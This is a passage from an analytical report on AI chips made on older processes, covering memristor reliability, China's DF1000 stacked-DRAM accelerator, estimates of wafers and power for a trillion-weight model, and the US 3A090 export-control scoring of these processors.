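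A failure rate of 1 percent, as in NeuRRAM, would leave about 60 million bad cells among the six billion needed for a 3-billion-weight model. Makers of storage chips handle bad cells with spare cells and extra bits used to detect and correct errors. A crossbar adds the currents from many cells before they are read, so the usual error-correcting codes don't work, and the network has to tolerate the errors.

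Endurance is the number of times a cell can be rewritten before it fails. *Progress of emerging non-volatile memory technologies in industry* (Hellenbrand, Teck and MacManus-Driscoll, 2024) gives about 10,000 writes for TSMC's RRAM. That is enough to load a new model's weights every day for 27 years, but far too few for the key-value cache. At NorthPole's speed, a 2,048-token conversation lasts about two seconds, so cells rewritten once per conversation would reach their limit in under six hours of continuous use. Samsung has reported 10¹² writes, but the paper's list of record figures includes both products and research devices, and a cell that does well on one measure may do poorly on another.

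Retention is how long a cell keeps its value without power. Hellenbrand and colleagues list TSMC's retention as ten years at 105°C. For storage, a cell's two states only have to stay distinguishable for that time. A much smaller change can make an analog weight wrong, so a buyer can't use a foundry's storage rating to predict how long a neural network will stay accurate.

### Who can make RRAM

Foundries developed RRAM mainly because the flash memory inside microcontrollers is very difficult to make below 28 nm. TSMC introduced its 40 nm version in 2019, and its 22 nm version is in Nordic Semiconductor's nRF54L wireless chips, according to TechInsights' *Advanced TSMC 22ULL Embedded RRAM Chip Unveiled*. The table shows what the main producers have done so far.

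| Company | RRAM node | Use |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 40, 28, 22 and 12 nm | Storage in commercial products; analog chips for TetraMem |
| Fujitsu (Japan) | 22 nm | Storage in commercial products |
| GlobalFoundries (US) | 22 nm | Storage, with technology it first licensed in 2020 |
| SkyWater (US) | 130 nm | Storage, with technology from Weebit Nano |
| DB HiTek (South Korea) | 130 nm | Storage demonstration chip, also with Weebit Nano |
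| SK hynix (South Korea) | 65 nm | Analog research chip with TetraMem |
| SMIC (China) | 40 nm | Storage, under a 2016 agreement with Crossbar |

It is less clear whether UMC, Taiwan's second-largest foundry, has a commercial RRAM product at around 20 nm. TechInsights' *Embedded & Emerging Memory Technology Roadmap* (2026) lists UMC among companies with commercial products at that size, but the list combines RRAM with MRAM, which stores bits magnetically. The 22 nm UMC product that Hellenbrand and colleagues describe is MRAM.

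Analog computing is a minor use of these lines. Hellenbrand and colleagues found few or no commercial products for AI in 2024, although they noted that development was speeding up. Weebit Nano, an Israeli company that licenses RRAM designs to foundries, began showing an in-memory computing board in November 2026. *In-Memory-Compute Research Platform Demo'd at electronica 2026* (Turudic, 2026) describes the board as a tool for researchers. A foundry that makes RRAM for microcontrollers has the materials and the basic process for analog chips, but it still has to learn to control the levels between on and off.

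### A Chinese producer without TSMC

A Chinese company could probably make memristor chips without TSMC. SMIC and other Chinese foundries have suitable mature nodes, and Peking University's RRAM came from a commercial 40 nm line. Using an older node sacrifices little memory density. TechInsights measured 17.5 million bits per square millimetre in TSMC's 22 nm RRAM, only 13 percent more than the 40 nm design behind the Peking University chips. One likely reason is that each cell needs a transistor big enough to carry its programming current, which doesn't fall much as the node shrinks.

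The experience of tuning devices and circuits together is harder to replace, and took TetraMem and TSMC seven years to gain. Chinese researchers already have a good deal of it. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing co-wrote the NeuRRAM paper and built STELLAR, a memristor chip that can adjust its own weights. According to *Hafnium-Based Ferroelectric Post-Moore Electronics*, training on the chip raised its accuracy on handwritten digits from 8.4 to 92.3 percent, and it used one thirty-fifth of the energy of a system with a digital accelerator.

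Losing access to TSMC would therefore slow a Chinese memristor company but probably not stop it. The larger obstacle is that nobody, including TSMC's partner, has shown an analog memristor chip running a large language model. A Chinese copy of the MLX200 would be useful in earphones and cameras but would do almost nothing to replace an H100.

Plain storage RRAM may offer a quicker route. A designer could store a model's weights as ordinary bits in RRAM and put digital arithmetic circuits beside it, as NorthPole does with SRAM. At the density of the 40 nm design, IBM's 3-billion-weight model would need about 780 mm² of RRAM, slightly less than the area of one NorthPole chip. The arithmetic circuits and key-value cache would need additional space. The weights would be stored exactly, and an endurance of 10,000 writes would be enough. The main drawback would be slower reads, since the fastest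 RRAM in Hellenbrand and colleagues' survey takes up to 5 nanoseconds to read and SRAM takes about one.

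## DF1000, a 14-nanometre accelerator with stacked memory

The DF1000 also combines ordinary digital memory with digital arithmetic, but its memory is DRAM, the type computers use as main memory, stacked directly on the processor. The chip is for data centres and is made on a 14 nm process, an older FinFET node. Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai company also called Orient Computing and DFSX, launched it on 13 July 2026. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, founded the company in May 2024.

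The DF1000 is a conventional digital accelerator, not a brain-inspired chip. It has no spiking neurons or memristors, and the only feature it shares with brain-inspired designs is the short distance between memory and arithmetic units. But it is a candidate for the same role, data-centre AI on an older node, and is much closer to filling it than Darwin3 or any memristor chip.

Dongfang Suanxin chose digital circuits because it considers analog ones too imprecise for anything beyond simple inference, according to the trade outlet Jiwei. The DF1000 supports 16-bit and 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which training usually needs. The company calls the chip "software-defined", meaning that software can change how data flows between the arithmetic units to suit each operation, so fewer units sit idle. Wei told China Electronics News in July 2026 that this design matters most for getting high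 performance from a modest process, and that the stacked memory mainly solves the bandwidth problem.

### Bonding memory to a processor

Most AI processors and their HBM sit on a slab of silicon that carries the wires between them. Solder bumps a few tens of micrometres apart attach both to the slab.

Hybrid bonding joins two wafers without solder. The factory sets copper pads into a layer of insulating oxide on each wafer, polishes both surfaces almost perfectly flat, aligns the wafers and presses them together. The oxide layers stick first, and heating then makes the copper expand until the facing pads fuse. DQIndia's *China claims new architecture using 14nm logic and 18nm DRAM* puts the spacing of such connections at less than 10 micrometres, and Dongfang Suanxin says its own is below one micrometre.

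A square millimetre has room for 625 connections spaced 40 micrometres apart, or a million spaced one micrometre apart. The company gives the DF1000's memory bandwidth as 6.4 terabytes a second. If each connection carried a billion bits a second, the chip would need about 51,000 of them, which would take up 82 mm² at the wider spacing and 0.05 mm² at the narrower one. An H100 has about 5,000 data connections to its HBM, and each has to carry more than five billion bits a second.

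The DF1000 has its DRAM above the processor, according to 朱 (2026) in *WAIC·现场*. Data therefore travels a very short distance, which saves energy.

### When bandwidth makes up for slower transistors

Suppose a language model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, and one chip can hold all of them. To produce a token for one user, the chip has to read 70 gigabytes and do 140 billion operations. At their rated speeds, the two chips would take this long:

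| | H100 | DF1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights | 20.9 ms | 10.9 ms |
| Arithmetic | 0.14 ms | 0.27 ms |
| Tokens per second | 48 | 91 |

The DF1000 takes almost twice as long to do the arithmetic, but this has little effect on the total time because both chips spend nearly all of it reading data from memory. A company official told 朱 that processors may use only 20 to 30 percent of their arithmetic capacity when generating text.

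Serving users in batches reduces the DF1000's advantage. Counting only the weights, it would reach its arithmetic limit at about 40 users, and the H100 would overtake it at about 80. With more than 150 users, the H100 would be almost twice as fast.

Long conversations favour the DF1000 again. The key-value cache of a model like Meta's Llama 3 70B takes up about a third of a megabyte per token at 16 bits, and a chip has to read each user's cache separately. If conversations were longer than about 3,000 tokens, the H100 would never overtake the DF1000, because reading the caches would slow the H100 more than arithmetic would slow the DF1000. But a hundred conversations of 8,000 tokens would need about 260 gigabytes for their caches alone, so the advantage depends on how much memory the DF1000 has, which the company's headline specifications don't include.

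ChinaTechNews's *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (2026) reports two language-model results released by Dongfang Suanxin, but gives no details of the set-up. The DF1000 reached 500 tokens a second on Llama 3 70B and took 20 milliseconds per token on DeepSeek-V3.2. By the calculation above, one chip serving one user would produce about 91 tokens a second, so the first result probably comes from several chips or several users. Comparing that result fairly with a GPU's speed would require knowing the number of chips and users.

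Bandwidth helps much less during training or when a model is processing a long prompt, because the chip can handle thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. Arithmetic speed is usually the limit in both cases, so an H100 should be nearly twice as fast as the DF1000.

### The specifications beside Nvidia's and Huawei's

The main measure of arithmetic speed here is TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second) at BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training. The DF1000 figures in the table are the company's own. The others come from Nvidia's data sheets and, for Ascend, the roadmap Huawei presented in September 2025.

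| Processor | Node | TFLOPS at 16 bits | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF1000 | 14 nm | 520 | 6.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 312 | 2.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 4 nm | 989 | 3.35 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 7 nm | 800 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | – | – (1,000 at 8 bits) | 4.0 TB/s |

The DF1000 has 53 percent of the H100's arithmetic speed and 1.9 times its memory bandwidth. According to TrendForce's *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026), it has a third more bandwidth than the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. Compared with Huawei's 910C, it has 65 percent of the arithmetic speed and twice the bandwidth. It can exchange data with other chips at 900 gigabytes a second, the same rate as the H100. Huawei planned to release the 950DT at the end of 2026 with a link more than twice as fast, which would matter for training and for models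 that need many chips.

Nvidia's newer processors have more bandwidth and much more arithmetic speed than the DF1000. The B200 reads its memory at 8 terabytes a second and is more than four times as fast at BF16. NorthPole has twice the DF1000's bandwidth, but only for data that fits in its cores.

The arithmetic figure is surprisingly high for a 14 nm chip. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm processor from 2017, reached 125 TFLOPS at 16 bits on 815 mm² of silicon. Dongfang Suanxin must therefore have packed its arithmetic circuits much more densely, used more than one piece of silicon, or both. Software-defined circuits don't explain the figure, because they help a chip get closer to its peak speed without raising that peak.

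### Wei's claim from 2025

Wei had argued for this design before the launch, saying in a speech on 25 November 2025 that 14 nm logic combined with 18 nm DRAM could perform comparably to Nvidia's 4 nm GPUs. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert:domestic 14 nm logic and 18 nm DRAM processes*, he also said it could use 85 percent less energy than "traditional architectures" and cost 57 percent as much, but he didn't name a processor for that comparison.

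Wei also gave more specific figures, 120 TFLOPS in total and 2 TFLOPS per watt, and said they surpassed the A100. DQIndia points out that the A100 reaches 312 TFLOPS, so Wei's total is far lower. His efficiency figure would beat the A100's, which is about 0.8 TFLOPS per watt at its rated power of 400 watts. Wei may have meant efficiency, but his claim about total speed was wrong for 16-bit arithmetic.

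The DF1000 is more than four times as fast as the design Wei described in 2025. At an exhibition in July 2026, the company displayed the slogan "14nm≈4nm", according to 红星资本局's *东方算芯展出DF1000* (2026). The slogan is reasonable for text generation if the DF1000 is compared with an H100 and the model fits in memory. For training, it would take about two DF1000s to match one H100, and more than four to match a B200.

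### Training or inference

Reports differ on whether the DF1000 is for inference or training. Electronics For You's *AI Chip Stacks Memory Directly on Compute Layer* presents it as an inference chip. China Daily's *New AI chip to boost computing hardware* (2026) says the company plans to introduce next-generation chips for training, which implies that the DF1000 is for something else. But the same article quotes Wei as saying, "Our current chips focus on the training level".

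Wei's own words are better evidence than the paraphrase, and other company statements support them. 崔 (2026) reported in *每秒520万亿次浮点运算 我国自研AI芯片取得架构突破* that the company launched the DF1000 with a range of cards, servers and clusters for both training and inference. The first system it delivered to a customer was a training cluster. The chip is therefore meant for both uses, although its high bandwidth is more useful for inference.

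### Heat, yield and the supply of DRAM

Stacking makes a processor harder to cool. A cooler normally sits on top of the package, so if the DF1000 follows the usual arrangement, heat from the processor has to pass through the memory. DRAM stores each bit as a small electrical charge, which leaks faster at high temperatures. Above 85°C, standard DRAM has to refresh its contents twice as often, which takes time and energy.

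The chip's heat output depends on its power draw, which the headline specifications also omit. At the 2 TFLOPS per watt that Wei claimed in 2025, the DF1000 would draw 260 watts. At the V100's efficiency, it would draw about 1,250 watts. The company sells a liquid-cooled system of linked DF1000s, but many makers of AI hardware sell liquid-cooled systems, so the cooling is weak evidence of where in that range the chip's power draw falls.

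Wei regards yield as the main limit on stacking. He told China Electronics News that the yields of stacked chips multiply. With one processor layer and four memory layers, only 59 percent of stacks will work if 90 percent of the chips in each layer do, even with perfect bonding. At 80 percent per layer, the share falls to 33 percent. Dongfang Suanxin bonds whole wafers before cutting them up, so it can't discard faulty chips first, and a good processor may end up under bad memory. Spare memory cells can make up for some faults.

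Bonding whole wafers also requires the memory chips to line up with the processors below them, so the company needs DRAM made for this purpose instead of standard memory chips. 网易's *7天适配大模型、年底千卡级集群交付* (2026) reports that all the DRAM is Chinese. The most likely supplier is CXMT, which Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, call China's leading memory manufacturer. They also describe a memory shortage caused by AI. In a shortage, using DRAM wafers for accelerators leaves fewer for phone and server makers.

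The DF1000 avoids the HBM chokepoint, but it depends on a Chinese factory making good DRAM in quantity. If the DRAM is the 18 nm type from Wei's speech, its finest patterns are too small to print in one immersion exposure, so they need multipatterning, though not EUV.

Dongfang Suanxin says that Chinese companies handle every stage from making the wafers to packaging, testing and building the servers, according to 快科技's *全球首颗大算力3D芯片！东方算芯DF1000发布* (2026). SMIC is the obvious candidate to make the processor because it has produced 14 nm chips since 2019. Chinese companies can handle all these stages while using foreign machines. Chinese foundries bought most of their immersion lithography machines from ASML, so foreign governments could still affect production through equipment, parts and servicing.

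### The first customer

In October 2026, Dongfang Suanxin, which deals directly with cloud providers, said it had delivered a cluster of 128 DF1000s to its first customer, whom it didn't name. According to NetEase, the company's vice-president, Guo Wei, said the cluster had run training for 72 hours without interruption and was already doing real work for the customer. The company also said it took seven days to adapt its software to train mainstream large models, including one called Step with 130 billion weights.

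These claims are more substantial than anything the makers of Darwin3 or the memristor chips have reported about large models. But 72 hours is short for a training run. At peak speed, 128 DF1000s could do about 1.7 × 10²² operations in that time. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 130 billion weights could learn from at most 22 billion tokens if it uses all its weights for each one. Developers usually train large models on trillions of tokens. The test is evidence that the chips and software work together, but not that they can finish training a leading model. The results also come from the company and its unnamed customer rather than an independent laboratory.

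The scale of production is also uncertain. In July, staff told 红星资本局 that the DF1000 was already being delivered in volume, while TrendForce reported that shipments would start by the end of the year. 证券时报's *从单芯突破到集群共生 WAIC国产AI芯片厂商全面进阶* gave a target of 100,000 chips for the second half of 2026. The October announcement described 128 delivered chips and a cluster of about 1,000 due by the end of the year. That cluster would match the peak arithmetic speed of about 530 H100s. Other deliveries may have gone unreported, but the company would need many of them to reach its target.

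The company's next chip, the DF2000, also at 14 nm, is supposed to reach up to 1,000 TFLOPS at BF16 and 15 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The DF3000 is supposed to double the arithmetic speed again and reach 20 terabytes a second. The company has scheduled the DF2000's launch for the last quarter of 2026, but Wei told China Daily that the next generation would only finish its design phase by the end of the year, and chips usually reach customers many months after that.

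Other Chinese companies are stacking chips. Guangyu Xinchen, also in Shanghai, says it has begun deploying its TC1000 series of stacked processors in volume, according to Hsiao (2026) in the trade newspaper DIGITIMES. Those chips are for devices outside data centres. Huawei has its own stacking effort, called LogicFolding, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, has argued that "stacking and clustering" can make up for China's older processes.

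But companies with access to newer processes can stack memory too. The American company d-Matrix plans to put 3D-stacked DRAM in its Raptor inference accelerator, Notebookcheck reports. If bonded memory proves reliable and cheap, a designer could attach it to a 4 nm processor and get the DF1000's bandwidth with faster, more efficient arithmetic. Wei himself warned the industry not to expect stacking to solve everything and called advanced processes fundamental.

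## How many wafers and how much power older processes would need

Most of the chips in these cases have run only small networks, so the silicon and electricity that a leading model would need must be calculated. The calculation assumes a language model with one trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and chips of 800 mm², the size of NorthPole. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 64 of these chips, which gives 51 working chips if 80 percent work and 32 if half do. The low case for each technology assumes the better yield and the high case the worse one. Both cover running a single copy of the model.

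### One copy in SRAM

Each NorthPole chip has 192 megabytes of SRAM in its cores, so about 2,600 chips could hold a trillion weights and nothing else. DeBole and colleagues' plan for the 120-billion-weight version of gpt-oss gives a more realistic figure. It uses 440 single-chip cards, 396 of them for the model's "experts", blocks of weights that the model uses only for some tokens. At the same number of weights per chip, a trillion weights would take about 3,700 chips. They also expect a rack of 288 cards to run a 70-billion-weight model, which works out to 4,100 chips for a trillion weights. Granite 3.3, the largest model they actually ran, has fewer weights on each chip, and at its density a trillion weights would take 10,500 chips.

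These chip counts leave little memory for conversations. If the model's key-value cache were like that of Llama 3 70B, stored at 8 bits, each token would take up about 0.16 megabytes. A hundred conversations of 8,000 tokens would then fill 680 more chips. A hundred conversations of 100,000 tokens, a length software agents can reach, would fill 8,500 more, over three times the minimum number needed to hold the weights. Some newer models compress their caches and would need far fewer chips for them.

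The best guide to power use is the system DeBole and colleagues measured, in which 84 cards and their servers drew 10.0 kilowatts, or 119 watts per card including the servers' share.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Weights per chip | 273 million | 95 million |
| Chips for the weights | 3,700 | 10,500 |
| Extra chips for long conversations | 0 | 8,500 |
| Working chips per wafer | 51 | 32 |
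| Wafers | 72 | 600 |
| Power | 0.44 MW | 2.3 MW |

Conversation length affects the number of wafers most. If only one assumption changes from the low case of 72 wafers, worse yield raises the total to 115, looser packing to 206, and a hundred long conversations to 239.

A redesigned chip could avoid much of that increase by keeping each conversation's cache in ordinary external memory, as Nvidia does in its racks of Groq-derived chips. Giving a hundred users 50 tokens a second each would require reading about 82 terabytes of cache a second. If those reads were spread evenly over 3,700 chips, each chip would read 22 gigabytes a second, which one channel of standard DDR memory can supply. The main difficulty would be spreading the reads evenly, because only about a tenth of the chips in IBM's plan for gpt-oss do anything other than hold experts.

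### Output and energy compared with GPUs

An Nvidia server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of HBM, enough for the same model. Its processors take up a fraction of one wafer, and the server draws about 10 kilowatts. But the 3,700 NorthPoles would produce more text, so a fair comparison has to account for how many tokens each system generates.

Each Granite 3.3 token passes through about 81 stages in 2.8 milliseconds, or 35 microseconds per stage. If a trillion-weight model's stages were equally fast and every stage were always processing a conversation, the machine would finish a token every 35 microseconds, or about 29,000 a second. At 0.44 megawatts, each token would take 15 joules.

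The eight H100s can read all 500 gigabytes in 19 milliseconds. If each read serves 64 users, they could produce at most 3,400 tokens a second, at about 3 joules per token. The NorthPole machine would need more than 50 times as many chips and five times as much electricity for the same output, though it would still be several times faster for each user.

Two of these assumptions bias the comparison against NorthPole. Cards holding experts that the model isn't using would draw less than 119 watts. But the servers alone draw 615 watts each when idle, and 230 of them would add about 5 joules to every token even if the cards used no power. GPUs also rarely reach their theoretical speed. If the H100s reached 39 percent of it, as Cohere measured on a smaller model, they would use 7 or 8 joules per token, and NorthPole would need about 20 times as many chips instead of 50 times. Even then, NorthPole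 would not have the large energy advantage that IBM measured on a model with 3 billion weights.

### The same model in memristors

Memristors should need much less silicon because each cell is small and can hold several bits. At three bits per cell, 500 gigabytes would fit in 1.33 trillion cells. *A 1.4Mb 40-nm embedded ReRAM macro with 0.07um2 bit cell* (Lee, Lien and colleagues, 2017) describes an RRAM cell of 0.07 square micrometres that needs only two to four extra masks. At that size, 1.33 trillion cells would cover 93,000 mm², or about 1.3 wafers.

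A crossbar that does arithmetic needs more cells than this, because each signed weight uses two cells. In Zuo and colleagues' scheme, the difference between two 3-bit cells covers every whole number from −7 to +7, which is almost the full range of a signed 4-bit weight. A trillion weights then need 2 trillion cells, or two wafers.

The cells also take up a minor part of a working memory's area. *EMBER* (Levy, Upton and colleagues, 2024) describes a memory block that TSMC made at 40 nm, with 3.1 million RRAM cells in 0.86 mm². The cell array occupies 36.9 percent of the block, and the rest is circuits for reading and writing. The table applies the block's density to the trillion-weight model.

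| Included in the estimate | Silicon area | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| 3-bit cells for storage | 93,000 mm² | 1.3 |
| Paired cells for signed weights | 140,000 mm² | 2.0 |
| Reading and writing circuits, as in EMBER | 547,000 mm² | 7.7 |
| 5 percent spare cells | 574,000 mm² | 8.1 |
| Losses at the wafer's edge and 20 percent faulty chips | 574,000 mm² of working chips | 14 |

Fourteen wafers is a fifth of the number needed in the low case for SRAM, even though the process is three or four generations older. A newer process might not reduce the number by much, because the density of cells may barely change. EMBER's array has about 9.9 million cells per square millimetre, and the 22 nm design in *A 3.6Mb 10.1Mb/mm2 Embedded Non-Volatile ReRAM Macro*, which stores one bit per cell, has 10.1 million.

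### Converters and accuracy

Fourteen wafers is too low an estimate for analog computing because EMBER only stores data. It reads 48 cells at a time, so it has one sensing circuit for every 65,536 cells. NeuRRAM, the research chip that Wan and colleagues built, has 256 converters for a crossbar with the same number of cells. At that ratio, the trillion-weight model would need 7.8 billion converters instead of 30 million sensing circuits. If each converter took up 1,000 square micrometres, they would cover 110 wafers, compared with two for the cells. Several columns could share a converter, but they would have to take turns, which would slow the chip.

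HERMES, IBM's phase-change chip, provides a check from real hardware. Its 64 crossbars hold about 4.2 million weights on 144 mm² of 14 nm silicon. At that density, a trillion weights would take 34 million mm², or about 1,300 wafers if half the chips work. This is a reasonable high estimate, but probably too pessimistic for a commercial design, since HERMES uses four memory devices per weight and its designers were not trying to fit as many weights as possible. However, a 40 nm version would need larger supporting circuits.

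The estimate for memristors therefore ranges from 14 to 1,300 wafers, and nearly all of that range comes from the area of the circuits around each cell. That area affects the estimate more than any other input for either technology. Even if the cells took up almost no area, the converters would still need over 100 wafers.

The cache for conversations adds to this total because it has to be stored in SRAM, as memristors wear out too quickly to hold it. At NorthPole's density, the cache for a hundred 8,000-token conversations would take another 13 wafers, almost as many as the weights take in the low case.

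Power is harder to estimate. The crossbars themselves would use very little. At the 11.9 trillion operations per second per watt that SK hynix and TetraMem reported for the faster setting of their chip, using every weight once would take 0.17 joules. But Wan and colleagues point out that such figures describe full crossbars and leave out the energy for moving data between them. NeuRRAM's buffers and the circuits that add up partial results are on a separate chip. If a memristor machine needed as many servers per chip as NorthPole, the idle servers alone would draw about 28 kilowatts in the low case and 1.6 megawatts in the high case. One advantage of memristors is that a chip can switch off the experts it isn't using without losing their weights.

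The need for accuracy could also raise the low case. Levy and colleagues stored two bits per cell, not three, and up to 0.3 percent of the bits were wrong before correction. They chose their conductance levels from measurements taken about three hours after programming, but weights in a data centre would need to last for months. If two bits were the practical limit, each weight would need four cells, and the low case would double to about 28 wafers.

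Digital RRAM avoids most of these problems. With two bits per cell, the weights would again need 2 trillion cells and about 13 wafers, plus space for arithmetic circuits and extra bits for error correction. EMBER takes about 4 milliseconds to read its entire contents at this setting, and all the blocks could work at the same time. Reading the whole model would take about 4.4 joules, while an H100 at full power uses about 100 joules to fetch as much data from HBM. This comparison favors RRAM because it leaves out the arithmetic and the links between chips, and batching would shrink the gap. Still, the gap is large enough to make this design more promising than an analog one.

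Training would be much harder to do on memristors than inference. It adjusts the weights after every batch of examples, often by much less than the gap between adjacent levels in a cell, so the machine would need a second, more precise copy of each weight in ordinary memory. The machine would also have to run the network backwards and store intermediate results for every layer. Writing every adjustment to the cells would soon wear them out. EMBER's cells lasted about 10,000 writes, and just adapting Granite 3.3 to NorthPole's lower precision took 128,000 steps.

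### What an older wafer saves and what it costs

The best-known argument against older nodes is a cost model that Saif Khan and Alexander Mann published in 2020 at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It compares the cost of making a chip with the cost of running it. *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs 17000* reports the model's wafer prices as $16,988 at 5 nm and $9,346 at 7 nm. A large processor cost almost the same at both nodes, $238 at 5 nm and $233 at 7 nm. These prices imply that a 5 nm wafer yields 71 of these processors and a 7 nm wafer only 40.

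CSET's *AI Chips* concluded that the electricity older AI chips use quickly makes them unaffordable, with overall costs at least ten times those of the newest chips. Khan (2020), in *Why AI Chips Matter*, applied the same ratio to a chip's typical three-year life.

That conclusion is weaker evidence against brain-inspired chips than it looks, because Khan compared similar designs on different processes, while NorthPole and the memristor chips save energy through different designs. He also counted all chips at 16 nm and below as state of the art, which would include NorthPole and the DF1000.

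Jones (2020), in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices*, argued that CSET's wafer prices were too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, partly because the model assumed the same profit margin at every node. Jones sells a competing cost model, but his explanation is convincing. TSMC writes off equipment over five years, after which the cost of making a wafer falls by more than half, and foundries keep much of that saving as profit. Correcting the prices would make older nodes less attractive to an ordinary customer, but a government that owned an old factory could get wafers for little more than the cost of running it.

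The next table combines two later sets of figures. *Defying Moore* estimates price and power at each node relative to 12 nm, which is set to 1. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured prices from around the time TSMC introduced each node.

| Node | Relative wafer price | Relative cost per transistor | Relative power | Rumoured wafer price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
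| 40 nm | – | – | – | $2,600 (2008) |
| 28 nm | – | – | – | $3,000 (2014) |
| 12 nm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 7 nm | 1.69 | 0.62 | 0.61 | $10,000 (2018) |
| 5 nm | 2.11 | 0.52 | 0.43 | $16,000 (2020) |
| 3 nm | 2.62 | 0.50 | 0.43 | $18,000–20,000 (2022) |
| 2 nm | – | – | – | $30,000 (2025) |
| 1.6 nm | – | – | – | $45,000 (2026) |

A 2 nm wafer costs about ten times as much as a 28 nm one did. Estimates differ on whether each transistor is cheaper on the newer wafer. *Defying Moore* reports that the cost per transistor halved between 12 and 3 nm, while Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that it stopped falling at 28 nm. Both report little or no further saving from recent nodes. Power use is a bigger problem than cost for older nodes, since a 12 nm circuit uses 2.3 times as much power as the same circuit at 5 or 3 nm.

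*Defying Moore* also argues that newer transistors speed up AI less than people assume. In its model, moving from 12 to 3 nm makes arithmetic about 14.5 times faster but leaves memory bandwidth unchanged. If a language model spends 64 percent of its time on arithmetic, 26 percent waiting for memory and 10 percent on other delays, the whole job becomes only 2.9 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on that mix, and by the same formula a job that was 90 percent arithmetic and 10 percent memory would run about six times faster. The model also assumes that the 12 nm chip has the same memory as the chip it is compared with, because HBM works with older processors. But a country under export controls can't count on getting HBM.

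In the low case for NorthPole, electricity costs more than silicon. Dividing the rumoured 7 nm price by 1.69 gives about $6,000 for a 12 nm wafer, so 72 wafers would cost around $430,000. Running the machine for three years would take 11.5 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $920,000 at 8 cents each. Packaging and 230 servers would add a good deal to the total. For memristors at 40 nm, the 14 wafers in the low case would cost less than $40,000, and the 1,300 in the high case would cost about $3.5 million.

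### Whether China has enough factories

One copy of the model would use a very small share of China's wafer production. SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, forecast in 2024 that factories in China would have the capacity for 10.1 million wafers a month in 2025, counted as 200 mm wafers, or about 4.5 million 300 mm wafers. SMIC alone reported a capacity of a little over one million a month by the same count in late 2025, which is about 600 wafers of 300 mm every hour. Even the 1,300 wafers in the memristor high case would equal only about two hours of SMIC's capacity.

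These totals include memory and many nodes too old for the purpose, and few of the lines make RRAM. But mature-node capacity is plentiful, and a foundry could convert a line with a few extra masks and the right deposition and etching tools, so memristors are limited by chip design rather than by the number of factories.

NorthPole-class chips are different because they need FinFETs and a country would want far more than one copy. Matching the output of 100,000 H100s on the trillion-weight model would take about 5.4 million of them, if the H100s ran at their theoretical speed. Those chips would require 107,000 wafers and 650 megawatts, compared with about 2,000 wafers and 125 megawatts for the H100s. A line making 20,000 wafers a month would need more than five months to produce them. According to Khan, factories able to make chips at 16 nm or below had only 8.5 percent of the world's capacity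 in 2019. FinFET lines are also a small part of SMIC's total capacity, and Huawei's AI processors compete for much of the same equipment.

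## The American chip rule applied to these processors

American export law has different rules for selling a finished chip to China, making one abroad for a Chinese designer, and making one inside China, so the same processor can be unrestricted in one case and blocked in another. NorthPole, for example, scores too low to count as a controlled AI chip, but since November 2026 TSMC would normally need an American licence to deliver a similar chip to a Chinese company that had designed it.

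The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a numbered list of the goods it controls. AI processors come under entry 3A090, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the limits for that entry. In 2026, BIS changed which sales need a licence and how it reviews applications, but not these limits.

### How entry 3A090 scores a chip

BIS measures a processor by its total processing performance, or TPP:

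TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Data sheets usually count this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. TPP is therefore normally the advertised trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in the longer input.

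The DF1000's advertised peak is 520 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 520 × 16 = 8,320. That is 73 percent over the main limit of 4,800. Every chip that reaches this limit falls under paragraph 3A090.a, the strictest for processors. The rule uses a chip's highest TPP at any precision, so 8,320 is a minimum.

Operations that a chip skips don't count toward its TPP. The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800, based on the 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations it can do each second when it uses every weight.

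With a limit on TPP alone, a buyer could replace one large processor with several small ones. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's "applicable die area" in square millimetres. A chip comes under 3A090 if it fits any row of this table:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
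| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The entry covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 only if its maker designs or markets it for data centres, so one made for robots or earphones is exempt.

NorthPole's peak of about 208 trillion 8-bit operations a second gives it a TPP of about 1,670. It does twice as many operations at 4 bits and four times as many at 2 bits, so its TPP is the same at all three precisions. This is just over the 1,600 threshold, but NorthPole's area of 795 mm² gives it a density of only 2.1, so it falls outside both 3A090.a and 3A090.b. A version 44 percent faster would reach 2,400 and fall under 3A090.b. Groq's first chip was made on a similar process but advertised at 750 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and its TPP of 6,000 puts it in 3A090.a.

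Older GPUs, and perhaps the DF1000's predecessor on paper, would also have fallen outside the entry under the same test. Nvidia's V100 is outside it, with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5. The design that Wei Shaojun described in 2025 performs 120 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which would have given it a TPP of 1,920. With more than 600 mm² of logic, it would have been outside too.

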